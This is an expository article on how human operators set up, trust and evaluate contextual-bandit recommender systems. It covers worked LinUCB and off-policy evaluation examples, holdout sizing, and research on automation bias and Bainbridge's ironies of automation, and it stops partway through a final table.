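# How human operators manage recommender systems, and the risk of overtrusting or misusing automated personalisation

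## What does the operator of a recommender system do?

A recommender system is software that selects which items, such as news articles, products, discounts in a game or advertisements, to show to a particular person. Personalisation means that the selection depends on who is looking. Shops and newspapers used to make such selections by hand or by fixed rule, and to a large extent they still do. Where software makes the selection, a human operator still has to set its goal, supply it with items and judge whether it is worth having. The operator may make the mistake of relying on the system where it does badly or overruling it where it does well.

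*Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits* (Maher, Gobbo and colleagues, 2024) describes operators as "typically non-experts in statistics and machine learning" who nevertheless choose the system's inputs and are responsible for its proper functioning. Operators differ from end users, who receive the recommendations and usually don't know what else the system might have shown, and from engineers, who build the statistical model and the servers that run it. Most research on explaining recommender systems is aimed at end users, as Maher and colleagues point out, so operators have had less help.

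### Three operators

Maher and colleagues' running example is a mobile game company that sells bundles of virtual goods at several prices and wants to increase the dollars spent per player. A marketer at the company picks the bundles, and the recommender system decides which player sees which one.

An online merchandiser decides what appears where on a shop's pages. At the American retailer Target, some product pages showed recommendation carousels in the same fixed arrangement for every product category and type of visitor. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, tested a replacement that ranks the carousels for each visit. The team's engineers still curated the list of 18 carousels, including "Best Selling New Arrivals" and "Save on similar items", and the system fills seven places from it. In curating the list, the engineers were also acting as operators,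 since one person can hold both roles.

Among operators, news editors have the longest tradition of choosing by hand. Editors at The New York Times used to pick all 50 to 60 stories on the homepage each day, according to the American Press Institute's *The New York Times lays out how editorially-driven algorithms influence its homepage*. Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper, explained in Nieman Lab that for parts of the page, editors or a query that follows newsroom rules now assemble a pool of eligible stories. An algorithm ranks the pool, and guardrails and business rules then adjust the result. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommenders, found that editors had a central part in shaping the system at every organisation except the news aggregators.

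All these people work with a list of options short enough to inspect item by item. A video service with a huge, changing library poses a different problem, which Maher and colleagues leave aside.

### How a contextual bandit works

All three examples use a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to spend coins to find out which pays best, so each option is called an "arm". "Contextual" means that the best arm may differ between users. The older tool, the A/B test, assigns users to options at random for a fixed period, then somebody picks one winner for everyone. A contextual bandit automates and personalises the assignment.

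Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, set out the procedure for the front page of Yahoo, and its steps are the same today:

1. A user arrives, and the system reads the context, a row of numbers that describes the user and the available options.
2. A reward model predicts, for each arm, the reward that showing it would bring, such as the chance of a click.
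3. The policy turns these predictions into a choice of arm.
4. The user clicks, buys or does nothing, and the system logs the context, the arm and the reward.
5. The model updates on the new record.

The log doesn't show how the user would have responded to the options the policy didn't choose, which is much of the reason bandits are hard to evaluate. Even so, on a Yahoo dataset of over 33 million events, Li and colleagues obtained 12.5% more clicks with a contextual bandit than with a standard one that ignored context.

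A policy that always showed the arm with the highest prediction would get stuck. An arm with bad luck in its first few showings would drop to the bottom, the policy would stop showing it, and no new data would ever correct the mistake. So the policy has to explore, which means showing options that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. The simplest way goes by the name of epsilon-greedy: on a small fraction of visits, epsilon, the system picks an arm at random, and on the rest it picks the arm with the best prediction. A more economical way is to give each arm a bonus for uncertainty and choose the highest total. Li and colleagues do this in LinUCB, the algorithm that Target also uses. Its score for arm *a* is

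xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

where x is the context, θₐ the weights that the model has fitted for that arm, and Aₐ a running record of the contexts in which the arm has appeared. The first term is the prediction. The second shrinks as the arm gathers data from similar users, and α, which people set, fixes how much uncertainty counts.

When the context is a single label, the formula can be worked by hand. If an arm has been shown *n* times to users of one kind and has earned R in total from them, its prediction is R/(n+1) and its bonus is α/√(n+1). Suppose, with invented figures, that a game sells a $1 pack and a $5 pack, that the only context is whether the player has paid before, and that α is $1.20. Among players who have paid before, the $1 pack has been shown 399 times and sold 40 times, so its prediction is 10 cents per showing and its bonus is 6 cents. The $5 pack has been shown 99 times and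 sold once, so its prediction is 5 cents and its bonus is 12 cents. The next four players might go as follows, with each score in cents as prediction plus bonus.

| Round | Player | $1 pack | $5 pack | Shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never paid | 3.0 + 4.0 = 7.0 | 0.8 + 4.8 = 5.6 | $1 | No sale |
| 2 | Paid before | 10.0 + 6.0 = 16.0 | 5.0 + 12.0 = 17.0 | $5 | No sale |
| 3 | Paid before | 10.0 + 6.0 = 16.0 | 5.0 + 11.9 = 16.9 | $5 | Sale |
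| 4 | Paid before | 10.0 + 6.0 = 16.0 | 9.8 + 11.9 = 21.7 | $5 | No sale |

In round 1 the system shows the pack with the higher predicted value. From round 2 on, it shows the $5 pack, although that pack's prediction is lower every time. The system is working correctly, but a marketer who looked at round 2 might well report a fault, because the $5 pack's predicted value is then half that of the $1 pack. The $5 pack has been shown a quarter as often, so its true value could plausibly be higher than the estimate, and it is worth showing it to a few more players to find out. If ten players in a row had refused it from the start of round 2, its score would have fallen to just under 16 cents and the system would have gone back to showing the $1 pack. Instead, one sale almost doubled the prediction, which suggests how unreliable a prediction from a hundred showings is.

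Working systems are often cruder than this. According to *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025), production recommenders often explore by uniform random choice, because it is easier to engineer and works with any prediction model, and they commonly update in batches, for example once a day. Target retrains its model daily on a window of recent days. User behaviour does not change the model between updates. Early results also come largely from exploration. In Target's test, the mix of carousels in the top place settled only after the first few days, so an operator who judged the system on its second day would have done so while it was still exploring.

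### What the operator decides

Commercial products present the operator's decisions almost as a form to fill in. *Design decisioning agents*, part of the documentation from the marketing software company Braze, lists these decisions. The "success metric" is the goal, the "dimensions" are the things that may vary, such as offer, subject line or sending time, and the "action bank" holds the specific options for each dimension. The operator also chooses the audience, the constraints and the experiment groups, which can include a holdout, a randomly chosen group excluded from the system so that its effect can be measured. Beyond this list, the operator must decide every month whether to keep the system running.

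Choosing the goal metric mostly requires knowledge of the business. At The New York Times, the data team and the editors agree on the outcome before anyone designs the algorithm, according to a talk by the newspaper's chief data scientist reported in UXDX's *Data Science at The New York Times*. The product may limit the choice, though. According to Braze's *Design your agent*, the self-service version can optimise only for clicks, while the fuller version accepts any business metric. Target's bandit likewise receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and Rath and colleagues leave rewards closer to actual sales for future work. The only thing the operator needs to know about the policy here is that it will optimise the metric exactly as written.

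Constraints limit what the policy may choose. Braze gives budgets, geographic restrictions and eligibility rules as examples. An engineer in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* described an editorial constraint, an expiry time for weather stories. Operators can write such rules without statistics, but they need some to estimate what is lost by applying them, because when a rule keeps an offer from a group of users, the log has no evidence of how that group would have responded.

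Choosing the arms is harder. The offer with the lowest average reward may still be worth keeping, because an arm's value in a personalised system is what it adds, for the users who get it, over the next best arm for those same users. A $10 bundle that nearly everyone ignores may be the right offer for two players in a hundred, and a popular bundle may be dispensable if another does almost as well with the same people. Adding an arm can also reduce reward while the policy shows it to users to learn how well it performs. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the reward that the best possible choices would have earned minus the reward that the policy earned. For a fixed set of K arms, d context numbers and T rounds, Li and colleagues cite an upper bound on regret that grows roughly with √(KdT), so doubling the number of arms raises the bound by about 41%. This is a worst-case guarantee, not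 a forecast for a particular shop, but it indicates that each additional arm or context field requires more data.

A context field helps the policy only where it changes which arm is best. A player's country may predict spending very well, but if the same bundle is the best offer in every country, knowing the country doesn't change what the policy should offer. Operators who know the market can miss this because they tend to ask whether a field matters to customers, rather than whether it separates customers who should get different things.

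Deciding whether to keep the system running requires the most understanding, because the operator must compare what users spent under the bandit with what the same users would have spent if everyone had seen, for example, the old default offer. Revenue under the bandit can't show this difference on its own, even when it is high. The operator needs either a holdout group or off-policy evaluation, which estimates from logged data how a different policy would have performed.

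### Trust, misuse and automation bias

Operators who cannot fully check a system have to decide how far to trust it. Researchers who study pilots, ships' crews and plant operators have developed a vocabulary for this that applies reasonably well to marketers. Parasuraman and Riley set out much of it in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks were not automated.

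In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See link these behaviours to trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust may lead a person to rely on the agent, but reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload and lack of time. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and tends to produce misuse, while distrust falls short of it and tends to produce disuse. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. Their example of distrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

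Lee and See consider not only how much a person trusts a system but also how specific that trust is, meaning whether the person trusts its parts separately or the system as a whole. A bandit may choose well for returning customers, because it has plenty of data about them, but hardly better than chance for new ones. An operator who trusts it equally for both groups will trust it too much for new customers, too little for returning ones, or both.

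According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A marketer who sees a bandit only through a chart of results has little more than performance information. Their trust would probably be high in a good month and gone after a bad one, regardless of how good the policy is. Knowing why the $5 pack appeared in round 2 is process information, and it would make the marketer less likely to overtrust the policy after good results or distrust it after bad ones.

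Automation bias is a narrower idea than overtrust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes it as a tendency to over-rely on automated alerts or recommendations even when other indicators conflict with them. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong cue, and errors of omission when they fail to act because no cue came. The paper recounts a classic 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never check the available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway.

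Under this definition, automation bias requires contrary evidence that the person disregards. A marketer displays it by keeping a bandit running because the headline figure is up, even though a holdout on the next tab shows no benefit. A marketer who makes the same decision without a holdout may be overtrusting the system, but has no contrary evidence to disregard. This second marketer needs someone to produce the evidence, whereas the first needs to look at what is already there.

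### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why the work that automation leaves to people is so hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony, in her sense, as a solution that enlarges the problem it should reduce.

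In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with what the designer could not work out how to automate, which is monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands skill, and skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be able to control the process well. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people acquire and keep it by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators take over only when something unusual happens, so they then need more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

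Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is also a problem in principle, because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator. The operator can at most judge whether those decisions look acceptable at some general level. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in training.

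Some of Bainbridge's argument does not apply to recommenders. Nobody has to stabilise a homepage by hand within seconds, and the half-hour limit on vigilance matters little to someone who opens a dashboard on Monday mornings. Bainbridge observes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A recommender is also easier to shut down than an aircraft in flight, since a shop can go back to its static layout in an afternoon. Bainbridge advises automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and inexpensive. The loss of skill probably varies. Editors who still assemble story pools by hand practise news judgement every day. A merchandiser whose pages are arranged automatically gets less practice in knowing what sells, though this is an inference from her argument, and Bainbridge had no evidence from shops.

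The operator of a bandit faces almost the same impossible task. A company adopts a bandit because no person could pick the right offer for each of a million players, and for the same reason no person can check the picks by reading through them. She also writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trouble is beyond control, which fits a bandit even better than a chemical plant. If the payment page for one offer breaks, a bandit will move players to other offers. Average revenue may dip only slightly, and the operator may not notice for weeks.

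Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and recommenders sometimes do. An engineer in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* recalled a system that linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue with an item about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors objected that this might be inappropriate, and they needed only editorial judgement, not statistics, to see the problem. A policy that earns 3% less than the old default would have earned can't be spotted this way, because each offer looks reasonable and revenue may even be rising for other reasons. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check the altimeter, but a marketer can make a comparable check only if somebody has set up a holdout or logged the data that off-policy evaluation needs.

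## How can an operator tell whether personalisation beats a simpler alternative?

If a game's bandit earns $1.16 per player this month, the same players might have spent $1.00 with the old default offer, or $1.30. The operator needs an estimate of that figure to tell whether the bandit did better, and a holdout or off-policy evaluation can supply one. Counting the clicks or sales that pass through the recommendations is easier, but it doesn't show what players would have spent with the default offer.

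### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, showed how much counting clicks on recommendations can overstate a recommender's effect. In their example, a shopper looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a hat recommended beside them. The click is credited to the recommender, though the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. In browsing logs from 2.1 million people over nine months, roughly 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came from recommendations.

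To find out how many clicks the recommendations had caused, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed nearly flat. More people were seeing the recommendations, but general interest in the recommended products had not changed, so the recommendations probably caused the extra clicks. Only about 3 in 100 of the extra visitors clicked a recommendation. At that rate, the recommendations would account for a quarter of the clicks on ordinary days. At least three quarters would probably have happened anyway, for instance through search.

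The 75% figure may not apply to other shops, because it concerns one kind of recommendation ("Customers who bought this also bought"), which was the same for every visitor, and because the products with sudden jumps were more popular than average. However, Sharma and colleagues cite a test in which a Latin American shopping site randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not. Those who saw them viewed 5–9% more pages, which suggests an effect similar in size to the Amazon estimate, which implies that recommendations caused about 8% of traffic.

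Recent work at Netflix shows a similar gap. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations. Yet *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that engagement would fall by only 12% if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone. It would fall by 16% with random recommendations and by 4% with the algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier. These estimates come from a statistical model of two million users' choices. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly varied how prominently Netflix recommended different categories, but they did not switch personalisation off.

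Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who get a recommendation for a title are so much likelier to watch it than people who don't. They attribute 51% of the difference to selection, meaning that the system recommends titles to people already inclined to watch them. Another 42% comes from targeting, because these people also respond more strongly to the recommendation, and 7% comes from the effect the recommendation would have on anyone. Click counts don't separate these three parts. The estimates also show that the benefit of personalisation depends on the alternative, so an operator should compare the bandit with what the company would use instead, such as a list of bestsellers or the old default offer.

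### Randomised holdouts

In a holdout, the software randomly assigns each user to either the bandit or the default, and keeps them in the same group on every visit. After some weeks, the operator compares average spending per user in the two groups, including users who bought nothing. Because assignment is random and both groups shop during the same sales and holidays, the operator can attribute any difference too large to be chance to the bandit, without knowing how it works.

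A holdout test compares the recommender with whatever the control group receives. In early 2025, Netflix ran a 60-day test on 8.56 million subscribers, in which the control group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other group received every update. Aridor and colleagues report that the updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. Two months of engineering therefore improved the recommender slightly, but the test can't measure the value of personalisation as a whole, because the control group had personalised pages too.

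If the bandit's true gain is 16 cents per player, a 10% holdout costs an average of 1.6 cents per player across all players and leaves the bandit less data to learn from. The time a test takes is often a bigger problem than the money. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a live test of a new search ranking at Airbnb takes weeks, partly because guests travel only about twice a year.

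Small effects need large samples because spending varies so much between users. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of users needed in each group at

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and σ the standard deviation of the outcome. With this many users, a real difference of size δ has an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose that one player in ten makes a single $10 purchase and the rest buy nothing. Average spending is then $1.00 and the standard deviation is $3.00. Detecting a gain of 16 cents takes about 5,600 players in each group, but detecting a loss of 3 cents takes 160,000, because halving the difference quadruples the sample. A smaller holdout spares more players but needs a larger audience overall. With only 10% held out, the 3-cent test needs about 890,000 players in total rather than 320,000. Many shops will never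 have enough customers to detect a 3% loss.

Some of the noise is avoidable. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that when two policies would make the same choice for a user, that user's spending only adds noise to the comparison. A bandit that shows the default offer to most players anyway would have this problem in a holdout test. Jeunen proves that giving such cases less weight makes the comparison more precise without biasing it, provided the probability of each choice is known.

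The length of the test also matters. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last three days to three months. The experts mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes sign later, and in 200 Netflix tests the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. One exception they name is aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue at first and then loses it as players leave. By contrast, when YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but ahead of the holdout group's after three months. A marketer who sells bundles in a game therefore has good reason to keep a small holdout group running for months.

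### Estimating the alternative from the log

An operator can test only one question with each holdout. If a bandit has ten arms and eight context fields, the operator may want to know what each arm and field contributes, which would take 18 more holdout groups. Maher and colleagues consider this impractical because it would divert a large share of the traffic, leave the main policy with less data and expose many users to inferior versions. They use off-policy evaluation instead.

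Off-policy evaluation works because a bandit that explores at random has already run small experiments on its users. The simplest method is inverse-propensity scoring, which estimates the value of an alternative policy π̃ from *n* records logged under the present policy π:

v̂(π̃) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π̃(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ

In record *i*, xᵢ is the player's context, aᵢ is the arm the bandit showed and rᵢ is the reward. The denominator is the propensity, the probability with which the bandit chose that arm for that player. The numerator is the probability that the alternative policy would have chosen it. If the alternative is to show everyone the baseline offer, the numerator is 1 for players who saw the baseline and 0 for all the others. The formula then uses only the rewards from players who saw the baseline and scales them up to represent all players.

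Maher and colleagues define the value gain of a set of components τ as

g(τ) = v(π) − v(π̃)

where π̃ is the present policy with those components removed. When τ contains every arm except the baseline, the value gain is what the bandit adds over the old default.

Suppose 1,000 players visit a game and the policy shows each one the baseline offer with probability 0.2. The 200 players who see the baseline spend $200, and the 800 who see a new offer spend $960. Total revenue is $1,160, or $1.16 per player. Each player who saw the baseline gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the estimated revenue if every player had seen the baseline is 5 × $200 / 1,000 = $1.00 per player. The estimated value gain is $0.16 per player.

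Averaging the 200 players' spending would also have given $1.00 here, because every player had the same chance of seeing the baseline. A real bandit chooses different offers for different people, which biases such averages. The weights correct for this bias, but not for a small sample. If every sale in the example was for $10, the standard error of the value gain is about 20 cents, which is more than the gain itself. The example would need around 6,500 players for a 16-cent gain to be two standard errors from zero. If a dashboard shows "+$0.16" without a range, the operator may trust a number that could easily be due to luck.

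The problem gets much worse when the baseline is rare. Suppose the bandit comes to prefer the new offer and shows the baseline with probability 0.01. About ten players in 1,000 now see it, and each has a weight of 100. One $10 purchase among them moves the baseline estimate by 100 × $10 / 1,000 = $1.00 per player. If one player in ten buys, as before, and exactly ten players see the baseline, the possible results are:

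| Purchases among the ten players | Chance | Baseline estimate | Value gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | $0.00 | +$1.19 |
| One | 39% | $1.00 | +$0.20 |
| Two | 19% | $2.00 | −$0.79 |
| Three or more | 7% | $3.00 or more | −$1.78 or worse |

The true value gain is $0.20. The estimate is right on average, but the operator sees only one of these rows, and in about a quarter of cases the estimate makes a good bandit look very bad. As a bandit correctly learns to avoid the baseline, it shows the baseline less often, so the comparison that matters most to the operator becomes less reliable. Requiring the bandit to show the baseline to a random 5% of players would limit the weight to 20 and the effect of one $10 purchase to $0.20.

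Analysts also sometimes cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. Because spending is never negative, capping biases the baseline estimate downwards and so overstates the bandit's gain. In the case with one purchase, a cap of 20 would reduce the baseline estimate to $0.20 and inflate the value gain to about $1.00. An operator should check whether the software caps the weights before believing a large, steady gain.

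### When the log cannot support an estimate

Reweighting cannot recover the response to an option that the bandit never showed. If the alternative policy would show an option to some kind of user, the bandit must have had some chance of showing that option to the same kind of user. This requirement is called common support, and the software may not warn the operator when the log fails to meet it. If nobody saw the baseline, the sum in the formula has no terms, so the baseline estimate is $0 and all of the bandit's revenue appears as value gain.

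Common support depends on how the bandit explores. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the propensities are simple to compute. With five arms and a random choice on 10% of visits, each arm other than the current favourite has a propensity of 2% and so a weight of 50. LinUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, is harder to evaluate because it involves no randomness. Between updates, it always chooses the same arm for the same context, so that arm has a propensity of 1 and the rest have 0. Inverse-propensity scoring can't use this kind of exploration, so the operator needs an engineer to add some random choices.

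Thompson sampling, another common method, does choose at random, but it doesn't produce a propensity. For each arm, the system holds a range of plausible rewards. It draws one value at random from each range and shows the arm with the highest draw. Suppose the mean reward is 10 cents for a $1 pack, with a standard deviation of 3 cents, and 5 cents for a $5 pack, with a standard deviation of 4 cents. If both ranges follow normal distributions, the $1 pack's draw minus the $5 pack's draw has a mean of 5 cents and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 cents. The system shows the $5 pack when this difference is below zero, which is more than one standard deviation below the mean and happens 16% of the time.

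With more arms, the calculation becomes an integral that generally has no simple solution. The system could instead repeat the draws and count how often each arm wins, but after 1,000 repetitions the estimate of a 1% propensity is still typically off by about a third, and the system would have to do this for every decision. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) derives exact expressions for the two most common cases, normal distributions for continuous rewards such as spending and Beta distributions for yes-or-no rewards such as clicks. In simulations, estimates that used these propensities converged on the policy's true value. However, the exact formula for yes-or-no rewards becomes slow to compute when there are many arms with long records.

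The system also has to log the propensity when it makes the choice, because the next update will change it. If a business rule then replaces the chosen offer, the system must log the probability of showing the offer that the player actually saw. Zhang and colleagues cite the complexity of real systems as one reason propensities are hard to obtain. An operator can't spot wrong propensities on a dashboard, because the results they produce look as plausible as correct ones.

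Even a correct estimate describes the period in which the data were collected. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, note that standard methods assume a policy will perform as well in the future as it did in the past, although preferences differ between weekdays and weekends and between seasons. They propose giving weight to past records that share a calendar feature with the period of interest, such as the day of the week, and using a regression model for whatever the calendar does not explain. In their experiments, this was substantially more accurate than existing methods. It still needs a comparable period in the log, which a game's first Christmas sale does not have. A holdout that is still running avoids this problem because it measures the bandit and the default under the same new conditions.

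### What doubly robust estimators repair

Instead of reweighting, an analyst can use a reward model to predict what each player would have spent with the baseline and average the predictions. This is the direct method. Its estimates vary little from sample to sample, but they inherit every error in the model. A doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the logged results to correct them. For a policy that shows everyone the baseline *b*, it is

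v̂(π̃) = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ, b) + wᵢ(rᵢ − f(xᵢ, b))]

where f is the model's prediction and wᵢ is the inverse-propensity weight, which is zero for players who did not see the baseline. The name refers to the fact that the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

The correction also removes some of the noise. In the example with a propensity of 0.01, chance might send 13 players to the baseline instead of ten. If each of them spent $1.00, inverse-propensity scoring would give $1.30 per player, because there were more of them than expected. If the model predicts $0.90 for everyone, the doubly robust estimate is $0.90 + 100 × 13 × $0.10 / 1,000 = $1.03, which is close to the truth even though the model was wrong.

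An unpredictable purchase still distorts the estimate as much as before. A $10 sale to one of those players has a weight of 100 and moves the estimate by $1.00, whatever the model predicted. The method also doesn't solve the problem of options that never appeared. There are no logged results to correct the predictions for those options, so the estimate is only as good as the model's predictions of how people would respond to an offer nobody has seen. Shimizu and colleagues class ordinary doubly robust estimates with the methods that fail when conditions change.

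### Removing one arm or one context field

A baseline-only policy is easy to define because everybody gets the baseline. To define a policy "without the $1 pack", the operator must also choose what to show the players who used to see that pack, and this choice changes the pack's estimated value even when the log is the same. Suppose the bandit shows the $1 pack to 400 of 1,000 players. They spend $1.00 each on average, and would have spent $0.90 with the $5 pack or $0.30 with the $10 pack. If the new policy would give them all the $5 pack, the $1 pack is worth 400 × $0.10 / 1,000 = 4 cents per player. If it would split them evenly between the other two packs, they would average $0.60, and the $1 pack is worth 16 cents per player.

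Maher and colleagues give a $0.99 offer a value gain of 17 cents per user in their interface, but they do not specify what the policy would show if that offer were removed. Giving each player the arm with the next-highest prediction seems the most realistic rule. A simpler rule scales up the remaining arms' probabilities proportionally so that they add up to 1. This will usually make the removed arm look more valuable than the first rule would, because it sends some players to arms that suit them badly. An operator deciding whether to drop an offer needs to know which rule the software applies.

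An analyst might also estimate the value of a context field, such as the player's country, by retraining the reward model without it. The new model may then infer much of the same information from the player's language or currency, so the country field will appear to be worth little. Alternatively, the analyst could keep the old model and average its predictions over all countries. The other fields then cannot compensate, so the country field looks more important. Both approaches use data from a bandit that had the country field, and a bandit without it would have explored and learned differently.

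These value gains also cannot be added together. Two near-duplicate packs will each have a value gain near zero, but an operator who deletes both may lose a lot of revenue. It is safer to remove one arm at a time and recalculate after each removal.

### How well offline estimates predict live tests

According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), companies usually eliminate most candidates with offline estimates, then run a live test to decide between the few that remain. At Airbnb, an offline evaluation takes an hour or two, but Zhang and colleagues found such evaluations too inaccurate to choose candidates for live tests, partly because the standard offline measure of ranking quality was often inconsistent with the booking rate.

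They therefore added an intermediate stage that shows real users a single list mixing the results of two rankings and counts how many listings users book from each. In 29 comparisons, this method agreed with the full live test on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and the correlation between the estimated effects was 0.6. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the live tests. Even so, a method that uses real, current users disagreed with the live test in nearly one case in five, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates from old logs.

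Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, had better results at the German retailer OTTO. They split live traffic between five settings of one model, with about 5.3 million impressions each, and compared the outcomes with offline scores calculated from past data. A 1% improvement in how often the top 20 suggestions included the item a customer clicked next was associated with a click-through rate about 0.9% higher. These offline scores were ordinary accuracy scores, not off-policy estimates, and the five settings differed only in how heavily the model weighted clicks and orders. The result supports using offline scores to tune a system that already works well, but it is weak evidence about whether that system beats a bestseller list.

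The most favourable evidence for off-policy evaluation comes from Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. They constructed a test environment in which they knew which of two algorithms was better, and ran 10,000 trials. In one setting, comparing the averages of two live groups picked the worse algorithm in 27% of trials, whereas inverse-propensity estimates from one algorithm's log did so in only 9%. Each offline estimate was less precise than the corresponding live average. But both offline estimates came from the same users, so a lucky sample raised both and the luck partly cancelled out in the difference:

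Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

A live test uses separate groups, so the covariance is zero. Konishi and colleagues used this to design a method for analysing live tests that needed half as much data as existing methods to make as few selection errors. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) takes the same approach and still calls live testing the gold standard.

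The 9% came from an artificial environment with stable conditions and known propensities, so it may not apply to a marketer's dashboard. The advantage also depends on how much the two policies overlap. The overlap is large when engineers make a small change to an algorithm, but small when a mature bandit rarely shows the baseline the operator wants to compare it with.

An operator who has both a value gain and a holdout for the same bandit can compare them, though neither the Airbnb nor the OTTO study did so. The baseline-only value gain and the holdout estimate should agree within their margins of error if they cover the same weeks and the holdout group received the baseline. If they disagree, the propensities may be wrong, or players who see the baseline every time may behave differently from players who see it occasionally. In either case, the operator should rely on the holdout when deciding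 whether to keep the bandit, and should distrust the value gains of individual arms and context fields until an engineer finds the cause.

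## Why can a bandit's averages and charts mislead?

An operator will probably look at the average reward of each arm before looking at value gains or a holdout. Players might spend an average of 20 cents when they see pack A and 6 cents when they see pack B. If the system had shown the packs at random for a fixed period, it would be reasonable to drop pack B. But a bandit distorts these averages by choosing who sees each pack and by using the results so far to decide how often to show it.

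### Who saw the arm

Suppose half of a game's players have paid before, and expected spending per showing (with invented figures) is as follows:

| Player | Pack A | Pack B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before | 20 cents | 18 cents |
| Never paid | 2 cents | 6 cents |
| Average over all players | 11 cents | 12 cents |

A bandit that has learned this shows pack A to players who have paid before and pack B to everyone else. If we ignore exploration, the dashboard then shows average revenue of 20 cents for A and 6 cents for B, and the bandit earns 13 cents per player. A marketer who drops pack B because it earns less than a third as much will cut revenue to 11 cents per player. Dropping pack A instead would cut it only to 12 cents.

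Most of the gap between 20 and 6 cents comes from differences between the players rather than the packs. More data would make both averages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to 11 and 12 cents. A similar problem affects tests in which an advertising platform shows two ads to different audiences.

The marketer can do better by comparing the packs within one group, using the few players who saw the other pack through exploration. Each average is then based on far fewer showings and is still distorted by how often the bandit shows each pack.

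### Two arms that succeed half the time

This distortion occurs even when all users are alike. Take two arms, A and B, that each succeed half the time. The system tries each arm once, then tries the one with the higher average again, and tosses a coin if they are tied. The first two trials have four equally likely results:

| First two trials | Tried again | A's expected average | Expected average of the best-looking arm |
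|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B fails | A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A fails, B succeeds | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both succeed | Coin toss | 0.875 | 1 |
| Both fail | Coin toss | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Average of the four | | **0.4375** | **0.6875** |

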